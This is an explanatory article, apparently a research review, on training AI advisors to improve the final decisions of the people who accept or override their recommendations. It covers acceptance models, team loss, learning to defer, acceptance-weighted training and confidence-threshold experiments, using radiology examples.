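# Training AI advisors with a model of when humans accept recommendations

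## The setting: an AI that advises and a person who decides

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. For example, a program marks a suspicious spot on a scan, and a radiologist writes the diagnosis. A classifier predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, and a doctor decides whether to pay for an outpatient programme. Researchers call this AI-advised or AI-assisted decision-making. The AI system, or advisor, makes a recommendation, which the person can accept as the final decision or override.

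Developers usually train an advisor as if it were going to act alone, by rewarding correct predictions. But when an AI advises a radiologist about a scan, its prediction affects the patient only through the radiologist's decision. Developers can instead train the advisor to improve the final decision, which requires an acceptance model, meaning a rule or fitted function that predicts when, or how often, people accept advice.

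### One decision, step by step

A radiologist is checking a chest X-ray for a nodule, a small round spot that may be an early cancer. An AI advisor analyzes the scan and recommends "nodule" or "no nodule", usually with a confidence, a number for how likely the recommendation is to be right. The radiologist accepts or overrides the recommendation and signs the report. The outcome may be an early treatment, a needless biopsy, a missed cancer or, most often, nothing at all. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same cycle of input, suggestion, decision and reward, where the reward also takes into account factors such as the time the person spends. In that version the cycle repeats, and the feedback lets the person learn when to trust the advisor, though in a clinic the feedback may take months to arrive.

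Two properties describe the advisor by itself. Standalone accuracy is how often it would be right if its recommendations were final. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated system that is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. An advisor can do well on both and still be useless. If one scan in ten shows a nodule, an advisor that always answers "no nodule" with 90% confidence is 90% accurate and perfectly calibrated, but the radiologist learns nothing from it.

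The acceptance probability, p, is the chance that the radiologist adopts advice that contradicts their own initial judgement. It covers only contradictory advice because, as Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) observe in *The Value of AI Advice*, advice can improve a judgement only by contradicting it. If the radiologist thinks the scan is clear and the AI's advice agrees, the report reads the same whether or not the radiologist looked at the advice.

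All this assumes a single exchange, and most of the research also examines single exchanges, according to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026). When a chatbot can answer objections and restate its position over several turns, a single number for acceptance describes its advice less well.

### Advice at once, or after a first reading

The advice can come at two moments. In the concurrent order, the radiologist sees the scan and the recommendation together. In the sequential order, the radiologist records an initial judgement, h, then sees the advice, then makes the final decision. Psychologists call the sequential order the judge–advisor system. Hospitals use it too. ClearRead Xray, a commercial product that Wolczynski and colleagues cite, advises radiologists after they have made their first interpretation.

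The sequential order is much more informative for researchers. Each case yields an initial judgement, advice and a final decision, so researchers can identify the cases where the advice contradicted the initial judgement and count how often the person switched to the advisor's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does this with 206 trials, from 27 participants, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and treats adoption of the AI's answer as a direct measure of reliance. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also computes its reliance measures by comparing first and last judgements.

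The concurrent order shows only how often the final decision agrees with the advice, and people who give way to advice at very different rates can agree with it equally often. Suppose a radiologist's reports match the advisor on 85 scans out of 100. The radiologist might have agreed unaided on 80 scans and given way on 5 of the other 20, which makes p 0.25. Or the radiologist might have agreed unaided on only 60 and given way on 25 of the other 40, which makes p about 0.63.

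One way around the problem is to give the same case to different people. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) assign each case to at least two decision-makers, one who sees the supporting information and one who does not. They treat the decisions with and without the information as potential outcomes, a causal inference term for possible results of which only one can occur in a given episode. Comparing these decisions gives the average effect of showing the information across a population, but does not reveal whether a particular radiologist changed their mind.

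Most studies of whether people rely on advice appropriately have used a sequential protocol. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such studies and counted 20 with a sequential protocol and 4 with a concurrent one (the categories can overlap). The review also separates over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. A single acceptance rate does not distinguish the two.

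Asking people for an initial judgement can change how they respond to advice, however. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's inferences along with the image. Others had to record provisional diagnoses before seeing the inferences, and could then revise them. The second group agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, rarely revised diagnoses that differed from the AI's, and rated its advice as less useful. Both groups took about the same time.

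The group that followed the AI more closely did only marginally better, even though the AI was more accurate than the participants, because that group also followed the AI when it was wrong. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked images on which earlier readers disagreed, so the size of the effect in routine work is uncertain. Still, the study is a reason not to estimate the acceptance probability p under one order and use it under the other. A developer who estimates p from sequential data and then shows the advice from the start will probably underestimate it.

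### The team objective

Team loss is the loss from the person's final decisions, with any cost of human effort counted in. For a case where the advice contradicts the initial judgement, it has three parts:

expected team loss = p × (loss if the advice is followed) + (1 − p) × (loss of the initial judgement) + effort cost

Wolczynski and colleagues give this objective in symbols. Let y be the truth, ŷ the recommendation, h the initial judgement, and V(y, d) the loss from a final decision d when the truth is y. Then

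L = p · V(y, ŷ) + (1 − p) · V(y, h) + k

where k is the contradiction cost, the effort of weighing advice that conflicts with one's own view. When the advice agrees with h, or the advisor stays silent, the loss is simply V(y, h). Training means searching for the advisor with the lowest average L over all cases. Other papers charge for effort differently, for instance whenever the person works the case out alone, and many maximise team utility, which rewards good decisions where team loss penalises bad ones.

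Here is an example with invented numbers. A wrong report counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0. The radiologist thinks the scan is clear, but the advisor recommends "nodule". When they disagree in this way, the advisor is right 80% of the time. Suppose p is 0.4 and k is 0.05. With the advice, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.61. Without it, the radiologist's first judgement stands and the expected loss is 0.80, so the advice is worth giving.

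Now suppose the advisor is right in only 55% of such contradictions. The loss is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.56 with the advice and 0.55 without it. The team would do slightly better without the advice, even though the advisor is still more likely to be right than the radiologist. With two possible answers and these losses, contradicting the radiologist lowers the loss only when p(2q − 1) exceeds k, where q is the advisor's chance of being right in such a contradiction.

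Ordinary training corresponds to p = 1 and k = 0, meaning that the person always accepts the advice and contradicting them carries no penalty. The loss then reduces to V(y, ŷ), so only the advisor's standalone performance matters. Wolczynski and colleagues let p vary from case to case with the advisor's confidence and the person's. A change to the advisor can therefore affect the loss through both what it recommends and how often people accept its recommendations.

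People may also have some ability to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) accounts for this with separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Team accuracy is then the share of cases that fall into one of three groups: both parties are right, the person is right and rejects wrong advice, or the person is wrong and accepts right advice. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of scans and an advisor on 90%, with independent errors. When the advisor contradicts the radiologist, the radiologist accepts the advice 60% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. The team is then right on 0.72 + 0.056 + 0.108, or about 88% of scans, which is better than the radiologist alone but worse than the advisor alone.

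The accept-or-override form is a simplification. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from a more general loss, in which the final decision can be any function of the case and the advice, and time to decide is a separate measure of effort. The person can ignore the advice, use it as it stands, or combine it with their own reasoning. But this paper also leaves combining for future work and studies only the other two options. The simplification loses little on a yes-or-no question, since the final answer must match either the advice or its opposite. It can lose more when there are a dozen possible diagnoses, because a radiologist prompted by the advisor to look again might settle on one that neither of them had proposed.

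### How advising differs from learning to defer

A neighbouring field, learning to defer, also trains an AI system to work with a person, and its formulas look much the same. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced it as an extension of older systems that decline to answer when unsure. Their model either predicts, in which case its prediction is the output, or says PASS, in which case a person decides. With s = 1 for PASS and s = 0 otherwise, the loss on a case is

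(1 − s) × (loss of the model's prediction) + s × (loss of the person's decision)

Here too a weight divides the loss between machine and person. The trained system sets the weight s, whereas p describes the radiologist's behavior, which the developer can influence only indirectly.

Under deferral, the system can route each case to whoever is likely to do better. In an example from Madras and colleagues, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse at it, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives a simple rule under which the model defers when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a threshold, which reflects the cost of calling the expert. An advisor can't use such a rule because the radiologist decides every case, whether the advisor changes its recommendation,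 changes its stated confidence, or keeps quiet.

Deferral and advising also differ in what the person sees. In a deferral system, the person decides without seeing the model's prediction and never sees the cases that the model keeps (*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, 2021). An advised person sees every case, along with the model's prediction, before deciding. The two settings therefore require different data. For deferral, records of people's unaided decisions can serve as a first approximation, though *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) objects that work relying on them leaves out how deferring affects the person's accuracy. For advising, these records can be used to estimate h but not p.

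A system can combine the two approaches, deferring on some scans and advising on the rest. The radiologist would still form a view of when to trust its advice, as Bansal and colleagues (2020) note.

### From mental models to a training objective

The idea of fitting an advisor to its user grew out of experiments on what people learn about an AI's mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* centers on the error boundary, which separates the inputs the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. A user's mental model is their guess at that boundary. For example, a radiologist might believe that the advisor is reliable except on scans of patients with old scars.

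To study such guesses, the researchers built a game in which online workers sorted objects on an assembly line, with recommendations from an AI named Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. A worker could instead press a "compute" button, which always produced the right label but earned nothing. Accepting paid more than computing only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time, so a good score depended on learning where Marvin failed.

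Workers learned, but some kinds of error were easier to learn than others. They scored higher when a single combination of features, such as red and square, marked the mistakes than when either of two combinations did. When Marvin erred only in cases with the marked features, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over the rounds, even if Marvin was sometimes right in those cases. When Marvin also erred occasionally in other cases, that share stayed close to 50%. Advisors with the same accuracy could therefore produce different team results.

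The game is artificial in a way that matters for the team objective, because its players had no expertise or initial judgement. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so the game isolates how people learn about the advisor and leaves out how they weigh advice against their own opinion. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a report on a user study with a combat game, offers some support from a different setting. Participants who understood the faults planted in an AI made better choices about when to use it, and could even move their own units to prevent the faults from arising. The report suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make the better partner.

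Improving an advisor can do harm if users rely on what they learned about the earlier version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate system that errs on those patients, and the doctor keeps trusting it. The researchers tested this in the assembly-line game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Teams did worse than with no update when the update introduced new kinds of error, and better when it didn't.

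Ordinary retraining does nothing to prevent this. The same paper measures compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. When one classifier that predicts deaths in hospital was retrained on 5,000 examples instead of 200, its predictive performance clearly improved, but compatibility was only 40%. The paper proposes adding a penalty to the loss function for errors on cases the old model got right. This penalty accounts for people's expectations only indirectly, through the old model's record.

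*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, presented at AAAI in 2021, brought the person's final decision into training. It optimises a classifier directly for expected team utility, assuming that the person accepts a recommendation whenever the advisor's confidence is high enough. The paper describes this as a first step towards building the 2019 findings into training. The game players had to work out the advisor's weak spots for themselves, whereas this method takes the person's way of responding as given and trains the advisor to suit it.

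## When an acceptance model changes which advisor is best

Training an advisor to account for how people respond to it takes extra data and work, which is worthwhile only if it produces a different advisor. It often does, but under some conditions the most accurate advisor is also the best one for the team, no matter how rarely the person accepts its advice.

### The neutral case

Suppose that the acceptance probability p is the same for every scan and every recommendation, that each decision stands alone, and that weighing advice costs the radiologist no effort. Advice that agrees with the initial judgement changes nothing, so every final decision can be treated as the advice with probability p and the initial judgement otherwise. Averaged over all scans,

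team accuracy = p·m + (1 − p)·h

where m is the advisor's standalone accuracy and h, in this formula, stands for the accuracy of the initial judgements.

Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of scans and could work with one of two advisors, which are right on 90% and 85%. If the radiologist accepts half of the advice that contradicts them, the teams score 85% and 82.5%. If the radiologist accepts a tenth of it, the teams score 81% and 80.5%. Lowering the acceptance rate, p, narrows the gap but cannot reverse the order, regardless of which scans each advisor gets wrong. A developer in this position can train for accuracy and ignore acceptance, although p still determines how much the advisor improves the team's accuracy.

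*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reaches the same conclusion for a person who follows recommendations at a fixed rate and otherwise keeps to their usual policy. If patients arrive independently and treating one does not affect the next, partial adherence changes the results but not the best recommendation.

### Acceptance that varies from case to case

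Now let p differ between two kinds of scan, again with invented figures. Half the scans are type A, which the radiologist reads correctly 95% of the time. The other half are type B, perhaps lungs with old scars, which the radiologist reads correctly 60% of the time. Unaided, the radiologist reads 77.5% of all scans correctly.

| | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on type A | 95% | 80% |
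| Right on type B | 75% | 85% |
| Standalone accuracy | 85% | 82.5% |
| Team accuracy if p is 10% on A and 70% on B | 82.75% | 85.5% |
| Team accuracy if p is 70% on A and 10% on B | 78.25% | 73.5% |

A radiologist who mostly accepts advice on type B does better with Advisor 2, the less accurate one. Its many errors on type A do little harm because the radiologist overrides nearly all of them. If the acceptance rates are swapped, Advisor 1 is the better choice, and the team with Advisor 2 does worse than the radiologist alone.

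Compared with Advisor 1, Advisor 2 is 15 points less accurate on type A and 10 points more accurate on type B. Each point counts in proportion to how often the radiologist accepts advice on that type of case, so Advisor 2 is better only if p is more than 1.5 times as high on type B as on type A. A moderate difference, such as 50% on type B and 40% on type A, would not be enough.

This arithmetic assumes that, within each type, the radiologist accepts right and wrong advice equally often. However, *Beyond AI advice* found that, across ten datasets, people adopted contradicting advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Part of this gap may come from differences between cases, if people adopt contradicting advice more readily on hard cases and such advice is also right more often on those cases.

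Suppose the person accepts right advice at rate r and wrong advice at rate f. The advice then raises team accuracy by r·u − f·v, where u is the share of cases on which only the advisor is right and v is the share on which only the person is right. If r and f both equal p, this is the neutral case, and the gain is p(m − h), where m is the advisor's accuracy and h is the person's. If r is larger than f, right advice on a case the person would get wrong adds more to expected team accuracy than wrong advice on a case the person would get right takes away.

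Suppose the person is right 80% of the time. One advisor is right on all the same cases and on another 2% of cases, so it is 82% accurate. A second advisor is only 80% accurate, but its errors are independent of the person's, so u and v are both 16%. At the rates of 34% and 20%, the first advisor adds 0.7 percentage points to team accuracy and the second adds 2.2. The less accurate advisor can therefore improve team accuracy more, even when both rates are constant across cases.

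### Weighting cases by acceptance

If p varies with the case, training should put more effort into the cases where people will listen. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, give the formal argument. Leaving effort aside, the team loss has one term for the advice and one for the initial judgement. If p depends only on the case, the classifier has no influence on the second term, so training can drop it. Write c(x) for the classifier's recommendation on case x and p(x) for the acceptance probability there, with V again for the loss from a decision. Let c* be the classifier with the lowest ordinary loss, and c′ the one with the lowest team loss, both from the same class of models. Then

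E[ p(x)·V(y, c′(x)) ] ≤ E[ p(x)·V(y, c*(x)) ]

The developer multiplies the loss on each training case by the acceptance probability for that case. An error on a type B scan, where the radiologist accepts 70% of contradicting advice, then counts seven times as much as an error on a type A scan. Advisor 1 has a weighted error of 9 points and Advisor 2 has a weighted error of 6.25. The difference of 2.75 points equals the difference between their teams.

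The inequality is true almost by definition, because c′ is the classifier that minimises the quantity on both sides. It doesn't show how large the gain is, and the gain could be zero. It also assumes that p(x) is known and depends only on the case.

The same paper tested the idea with TeamRules, a method that builds its advice from short if-then rules and weights training cases by acceptance. The people were simulated, and TeamRules had exact information about which advice they would accept. One of the five datasets was a checkerboard pattern on which the researchers restricted the rules so that no model could exceed 50% accuracy by itself. When the simulated people's acceptance only loosely matched their own weaknesses and effort carried no penalty, the team's error on this dataset was 8.4% with TeamRules, 9.3% without advice and 17.7% with a rule model trained for accuracy. On a dataset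 of loan decisions, the corresponding errors were 21.1%, 22.9% and 24.1%.

Not all of that gain comes from weighting, because TeamRules also uses the person's past decisions and withholds advice where it predicts that advice will not help. A comparison method that used past decisions but no acceptance model came close on the loan data, with an error of 21.5%. When the simulated people accepted advice exactly where they were weak, the ordinary model trained for accuracy produced the best team performance on three of the five datasets. Such people do not need bad advice withheld, and TeamRules did worse because it had to learn from data when to give advice.

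Other acceptance models lead to other weights. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) consider people who are open to advice only when their own confidence is below a threshold that varies from decision to decision. The best weight for a case is then the chance that the threshold is above the person's confidence. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the weight is one minus the confidence.

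### When one model can be best everywhere

An advisor that was right on 95% of type A cases and 85% of type B cases would do at least as well as both advisors in the example, whatever the acceptance rates. Acceptance matters to the choice only because the developer cannot have both strengths in one model. If a single model can give the best achievable answer on every case, it is still the best choice after the losses are multiplied by p(x). Even the best achievable answer can be wrong. One dataset in *Beyond AI advice* concerns whether offenders will be arrested again, and the advisor was right on 67% of those cases. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable with the information in the records.

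This issue also arises in statistics under covariate shift, where the mix of cases a model is used on differs from the mix in its training data. Weighting by acceptance has the same form, because it trains the model for a population with more of the cases where people accept advice. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary unweighted fitting is optimal when the model class contains the truth, a result that goes back partly to Shimodaira (2000). The case for weighting depends on the class being too limited to contain the truth. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that this happens in practice.

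Weighting can also make the fitted model unstable if a few cases carry very large weights, because the fit then depends heavily on those cases. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proposes averaging models that apply the weights to different degrees. When the model class is adequate, the method moves back towards the unweighted fit. An advisor's developer could adapt this idea, particularly when the acceptance probabilities are rough estimates.

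Another complication is that in large neural networks, the effect of weighting the training examples can fade as training continues. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weights that favoured one class over another by ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after enough training most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same with pictures of cats and dogs. After about 230 passes through the data, networks with different weights all labelled half of the test pictures as dogs, which was the true share.

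If a network can fit every training case, weighting the cases by the acceptance model doesn't change which ones it gets right. The network may still make mistakes on new cases where people accept its recommendations. The acceptance model would then matter to the team's performance, but weighting the training cases would be a poor way to use it.

This affects how to interpret the experiment by Amin and colleagues, which used pictures of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. They simulated people who were 65.1% accurate, based on the answers and confidence of real annotators. A network trained for its own accuracy was right on 69.9% of pictures, and its team was right on 69.1%. A network trained for team accuracy was right on only 65.0%, but its team was right on 70.9%. However, the researchers stopped training at about human-level accuracy, "to preserve room for human contribution". Longer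 training would probably have made both networks much more accurate and reduced the effect of the weights.

They also derive a lower bound on what a system gains by switching between two specialist models, one for cases where people are confident and one for cases where they are not, instead of using a single compromise model. The bound grows with the square of the distance between the two specialists' best parameters, so the guaranteed gain is zero if the same parameters suit both kinds of case.

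### Acceptance that depends on the advice

The probability of acceptance, p, can depend on the advisor's recommendation and confidence as well as on the case. Suppose a radiologist accepts 80% of advice that contradicts their own reading when it reports a nodule, but only 20% when it reports a clear scan. If the radiologist had read the scan correctly, a false "nodule" leads to a wrong report four times as often as a false "no nodule", so two advisors with the same number of errors can produce teams with quite different accuracy.

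Case weights no longer solve the problem. Changing the advisor now changes p, which also changes the term that multiplies the loss of the initial judgement by 1 − p, so training cannot drop that term. Bansal and colleagues point out that the weights would depend on the output of a classifier that the developer has not yet trained. One could train, recompute the weights and train again, but this tended to oscillate in their early trials. They optimised team utility directly instead.

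Stated confidence can matter even when every recommendation is right. On an artificial dataset called Moons, a small neural network classified all cases correctly after ordinary training. Retraining it for the team left its accuracy at 100% but raised expected team utility from 0.944 to 0.993, because the network became more confident. Much of this increase arises because expected utility is calculated directly from the network's confidence in the right answer. Utility computed from the simulated decisions rose only from 0.989 to 0.995. The simulated person never made mistakes, but solving a case alone reduced utility by 0.5, so this rise means that the share of cases they solved alone fell from about 2% to about 1%.

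Effort can also change the ranking. If the effort of dealing with each contradiction counts as a loss of k, the team's score falls by k times the share of cases on which the advisor contradicts the person. When p is 0.5 and k is 0.1, an advisor that is two percentage points more accurate than another, but contradicts the person on ten more cases in every hundred, loses its whole lead in team score.

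The last condition of the neutral case is that decisions are independent. Advice to start an unfamiliar drug may be excellent if the doctor also follows the advice on later doses, but harmful if the doctor goes back to old habits. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet construct an example where a plan that is optimal when fully followed does worse than usual practice when the person follows it only part of the time.

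### As advisors approach perfect accuracy

The more accurate two advisors are, the less a team can gain by choosing between them based on where their errors fall. When the probability that a person accepts a recommendation depends only on the case, switching advisors can change team accuracy by at most the error rate of the worse advisor. If both are right on 99% of cases, using even a perfect acceptance model to choose between them can raise team accuracy by at most one percentage point.

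The team can still be much less accurate than its advisor. If the radiologist in the two-advisor example had a perfect advisor but still accepted only 10% of its recommendations on type A and 70% on type B, the team would score 91.75%. The missing 8.25 points all come from correct advice that the radiologist rejects, so improving the advisor's accuracy can't recover them. In the neutral case, each extra point of acceptance is worth m − h, which grows as the advisor improves.

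Evidence from real users supports this. *Beyond AI advice* reanalysed a study of fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51% of the time and the advisor 87%. According to the reanalysis, people could have done much better by taking more of the advice, even without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. Help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger model, did better alone than people did with its help. The researchers estimate that the right level of trust would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama-3.1-8b.

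Kong and colleagues also show that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate when the AI relies on much of the same evidence as the person and the person counts that evidence twice. This is mainly a problem with weak advisors. If the person trusts the AI fully and already has 80% of its evidence, then under their formula team accuracy falls as the AI's evidence improves, until that evidence is about a quarter as informative as the person's. Accuracy then rises, and passes the person's unaided level once the AI's evidence is 60% as informative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds a range in which it is best to withhold a weak AI's advice until the AI is capable enough.

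When decisions are linked, higher accuracy does not protect against the harm of partly followed advice. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example, the plan that does harm when half-followed is the best possible plan for someone who follows it completely. An advisor that always found the ideal treatment, assuming the doctor would carry it through, would recommend that plan.

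## The person accepts when the AI is confident enough

In their 2021 paper on training for team utility, Bansal and colleagues use one of the simplest acceptance models. The person accepts the advisor's recommendation if its stated confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise ignores the recommendation and solves the case alone. The developer can calculate the threshold from the person's accuracy and the penalties for mistakes and effort, instead of estimating it from records of people's choices.

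In *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, the first version of the paper, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) asked whether the most accurate AI is the best teammate and answered "No". The abstract of the published version says "not necessarily", and the experiments support this softer answer.

### Payoffs and assumptions

The person gains 1 for a correct final decision and loses β, the mistake penalty, for a wrong one. Accepting advice takes no effort, but a person who solves the case also loses λ, the solving cost.

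| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

In the main experiments β is 1 and λ is 0.5. A radiologist who accepts correct advice then earns 1, and one who reads the scan and reaches the same answer earns 0.5. These settings penalize effort heavily, since reading one scan takes away half the value of a correct report.

The model makes three assumptions about the person. When they solve a case themselves, they are right with probability a, whether the case is easy or hard. They choose the option with the higher expected payoff. They also trust the stated confidence, so if the advisor reports 80%, they believe its recommendation has an 80% chance of being right.

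The person in this model has no initial judgement. They either adopt the advice without working on the case or ignore it and solve the case themselves. The solving cost therefore applies to every case they solve, unlike the contradiction cost k, which applies only when advice conflicts with a judgement they already hold. An advisor can be useful to them even if it is less accurate than they are, because accepting its advice saves effort.

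### The threshold

Let q be the advisor's stated confidence. Accepting has an expected payoff of

q − (1 − q)β = (1 + β)q − β

and solving has an expected payoff of

a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

The person accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which means when q is at least

c = a − λ/(1 + β)

If effort carried no penalty, the person would accept only advice at least as reliable as their own work. The effort penalty lowers this threshold by λ/(1 + β), where 1 + β is the difference in payoff between a right decision and a wrong one. With λ at 0.5, the thresholds are as follows.

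| Person's accuracy | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.717 |
| a = 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.775 | 0.817 |
| a = 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.917 |

At β = 1, even a radiologist who never makes mistakes accepts advice with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, because the expected loss from the error, 0.5, is no greater than the effort of solving the case. On a yes-or-no question, the advisor's stated confidence can't fall below 0.5, so a radiologist with 80% accuracy and β = 1 accepts nearly everything and solves only the cases where the advisor is close to guessing.

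### Utility on a single case

During training the true answer is known. Let g be the probability that the classifier gives to that answer. The expected team utility on the case is

- (1 + β)g − β, if the stated confidence is at least c
- (1 + β)a − β − λ, otherwise.

The stated confidence belongs to the recommended answer, which may be the wrong one. On a yes-or-no question it is the larger of g and 1 − g. For a radiologist who is always right, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, some values are:

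| Probability given to the true answer | What the radiologist does | Expected team utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | accepts right advice | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | accepts right advice | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | solves | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | solves | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | accepts wrong advice | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | accepts wrong advice | −0.8 |

The utility is flat in the middle, where the radiologist solves the case. Above 0.75 it rises smoothly as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. At 0.25 it drops by a whole point, because the classifier becomes confident enough in the wrong answer that the radiologist accepts it.

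The formula for accepted advice contains an approximation. When the radiologist accepts a recommendation, the payoff is 1 if the report is right and −β if it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues instead treat the decision as right with probability g. In the published paper, they call the result expected utility, and they separately measure empirical utility, which uses the actual payoffs of the simulated decisions. The two measures can move in opposite directions.

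### Why training starts from an ordinary classifier

Developers usually train classifiers by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. This requires a nonzero slope, but the slope of empirical utility is almost always zero because a tiny change in confidence usually doesn't change any decision.

In an example from *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (2022), a model must pick the better of two agents, whose true costs are 0 and 1. Every prediction that ranks them wrongly leads to the same loss of 1, so a model that starts with such a prediction gets no signal about how to improve it. According to *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025), most research on training predictive models for the decisions they lead to has tried to avoid this problem, for example by smoothing the decision rule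 or replacing the loss with a smoother one.

Using g in place of the actual outcome gives the utility a slope wherever the person accepts the recommendation. But where the person solves the case themselves, the classifier doesn't affect the utility, so the gradient is still zero. Bansal and colleagues at first started training from random parameters, which made the classifiers unsure about every example, so the simulated person solved every case and the loss never changed.

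They therefore first trained each classifier in the ordinary way, using log loss, which is minus the logarithm of g. This produced confident predictions on some cases, and training for the team could start from there.

In the 2020 version, the team loss is the negative logarithm of the expected utility, shifted so that the lowest possible utility is zero. Where the person accepts, the shifted utility is (1 + β)g, so the loss equals ordinary log loss plus a constant. Training therefore differs from ordinary training only in the flat region.

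This starting point may also limit which solutions training can reach. Bansal and colleagues found that on the datasets where retraining did not raise utility, the retrained classifier made the same predictions as the original. The original may have been a local optimum, which no small step could improve. Using Adam, another common optimiser, did not help.

The paper's appendix suggests a variation of the acceptance model that would remove the flat region. With a small probability ε, the person chooses at random between accepting and solving, so they accept even advice the AI is unsure about with probability ε/2. If ε is 0.1, the utility in the formerly flat region has 5% of the slope it would have if the person always accepted, which is enough for gradient descent to move in the right direction. The variation also makes the model of the person slightly more realistic.

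Another possible remedy is to add some ordinary prediction loss to the objective. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) found that a decision loss was extremely flat and that mixing in the prediction loss gave it more curvature. For an advisor, however, this would also pull the classifier back towards accuracy on cases the person will solve anyway.

### The first experiments

The experiments used six datasets. Two of them, Scenario1 and Moons, are artificial, with 10,000 points and two features each. The other four are real: German credit records (1,000 cases), credit data from the company FICO (9,861), recidivism records (6,172) and the MIMIC hospital data (21,139). The researchers trained a linear classifier and a small neural network with two hidden layers on each dataset. The people were simulated and followed the threshold rule exactly.

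The 2020 version averaged the results over 150 runs. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary training, followed by the change after training for the team.

| Dataset | Linear, accuracy | Linear, utility | Neural, accuracy | Neural, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.86 (−0.16) | 0.59 (+0.165) | 0.98 (−0.04) | 0.84 (+0.008) |
| Moons | 0.89 (−0.01) | 0.81 (+0.020) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.99 (+0.007) |
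| German | 0.75 (−0.004) | 0.61 (+0.009) | 0.74 (−0.02) | 0.61 (+0.003) |
| MIMIC | 0.88 (0.00) | 0.80 (+0.001) | 0.88 (0.00) | 0.80 (+0.003) |
| Recidivism | 0.68 (0.00) | 0.53 (0.000) | 0.67 (0.00) | 0.52 (+0.001) |
| FICO | 0.73 (0.00) | 0.58 (0.000) | 0.72 (+0.01) | 0.56 (+0.018) |

The large gain is on Scenario1, which the researchers designed to show how the most accurate classifier can fail a team. The linear classifier lost 16 points of accuracy there, mostly on examples the person would solve anyway, but it made more predictions that were confident enough for the person to accept. On Moons, by contrast, it made fewer predictions with very high confidence but was more accurate when the person accepted its advice.

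On the real datasets, the largest gain was 0.018 and most were below 0.005. Bansal and colleagues suggest that either these datasets leave little room for improvement or the optimisation failed to find larger gains. They could not tell which, because nobody knows the best achievable utility.

They also looked for properties of the data that might explain the small gains. The number of features made no clear difference. They reported that balancing the classes in the German and MIMIC data increased the gains, but their figures show an increase for only two of the four combinations of dataset and model. On the German data, the neural network's gain rose from 0.003 to 0.024, while the linear classifier's fell from 0.009 to 0.004.

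### Expected utility rises, empirical utility often falls

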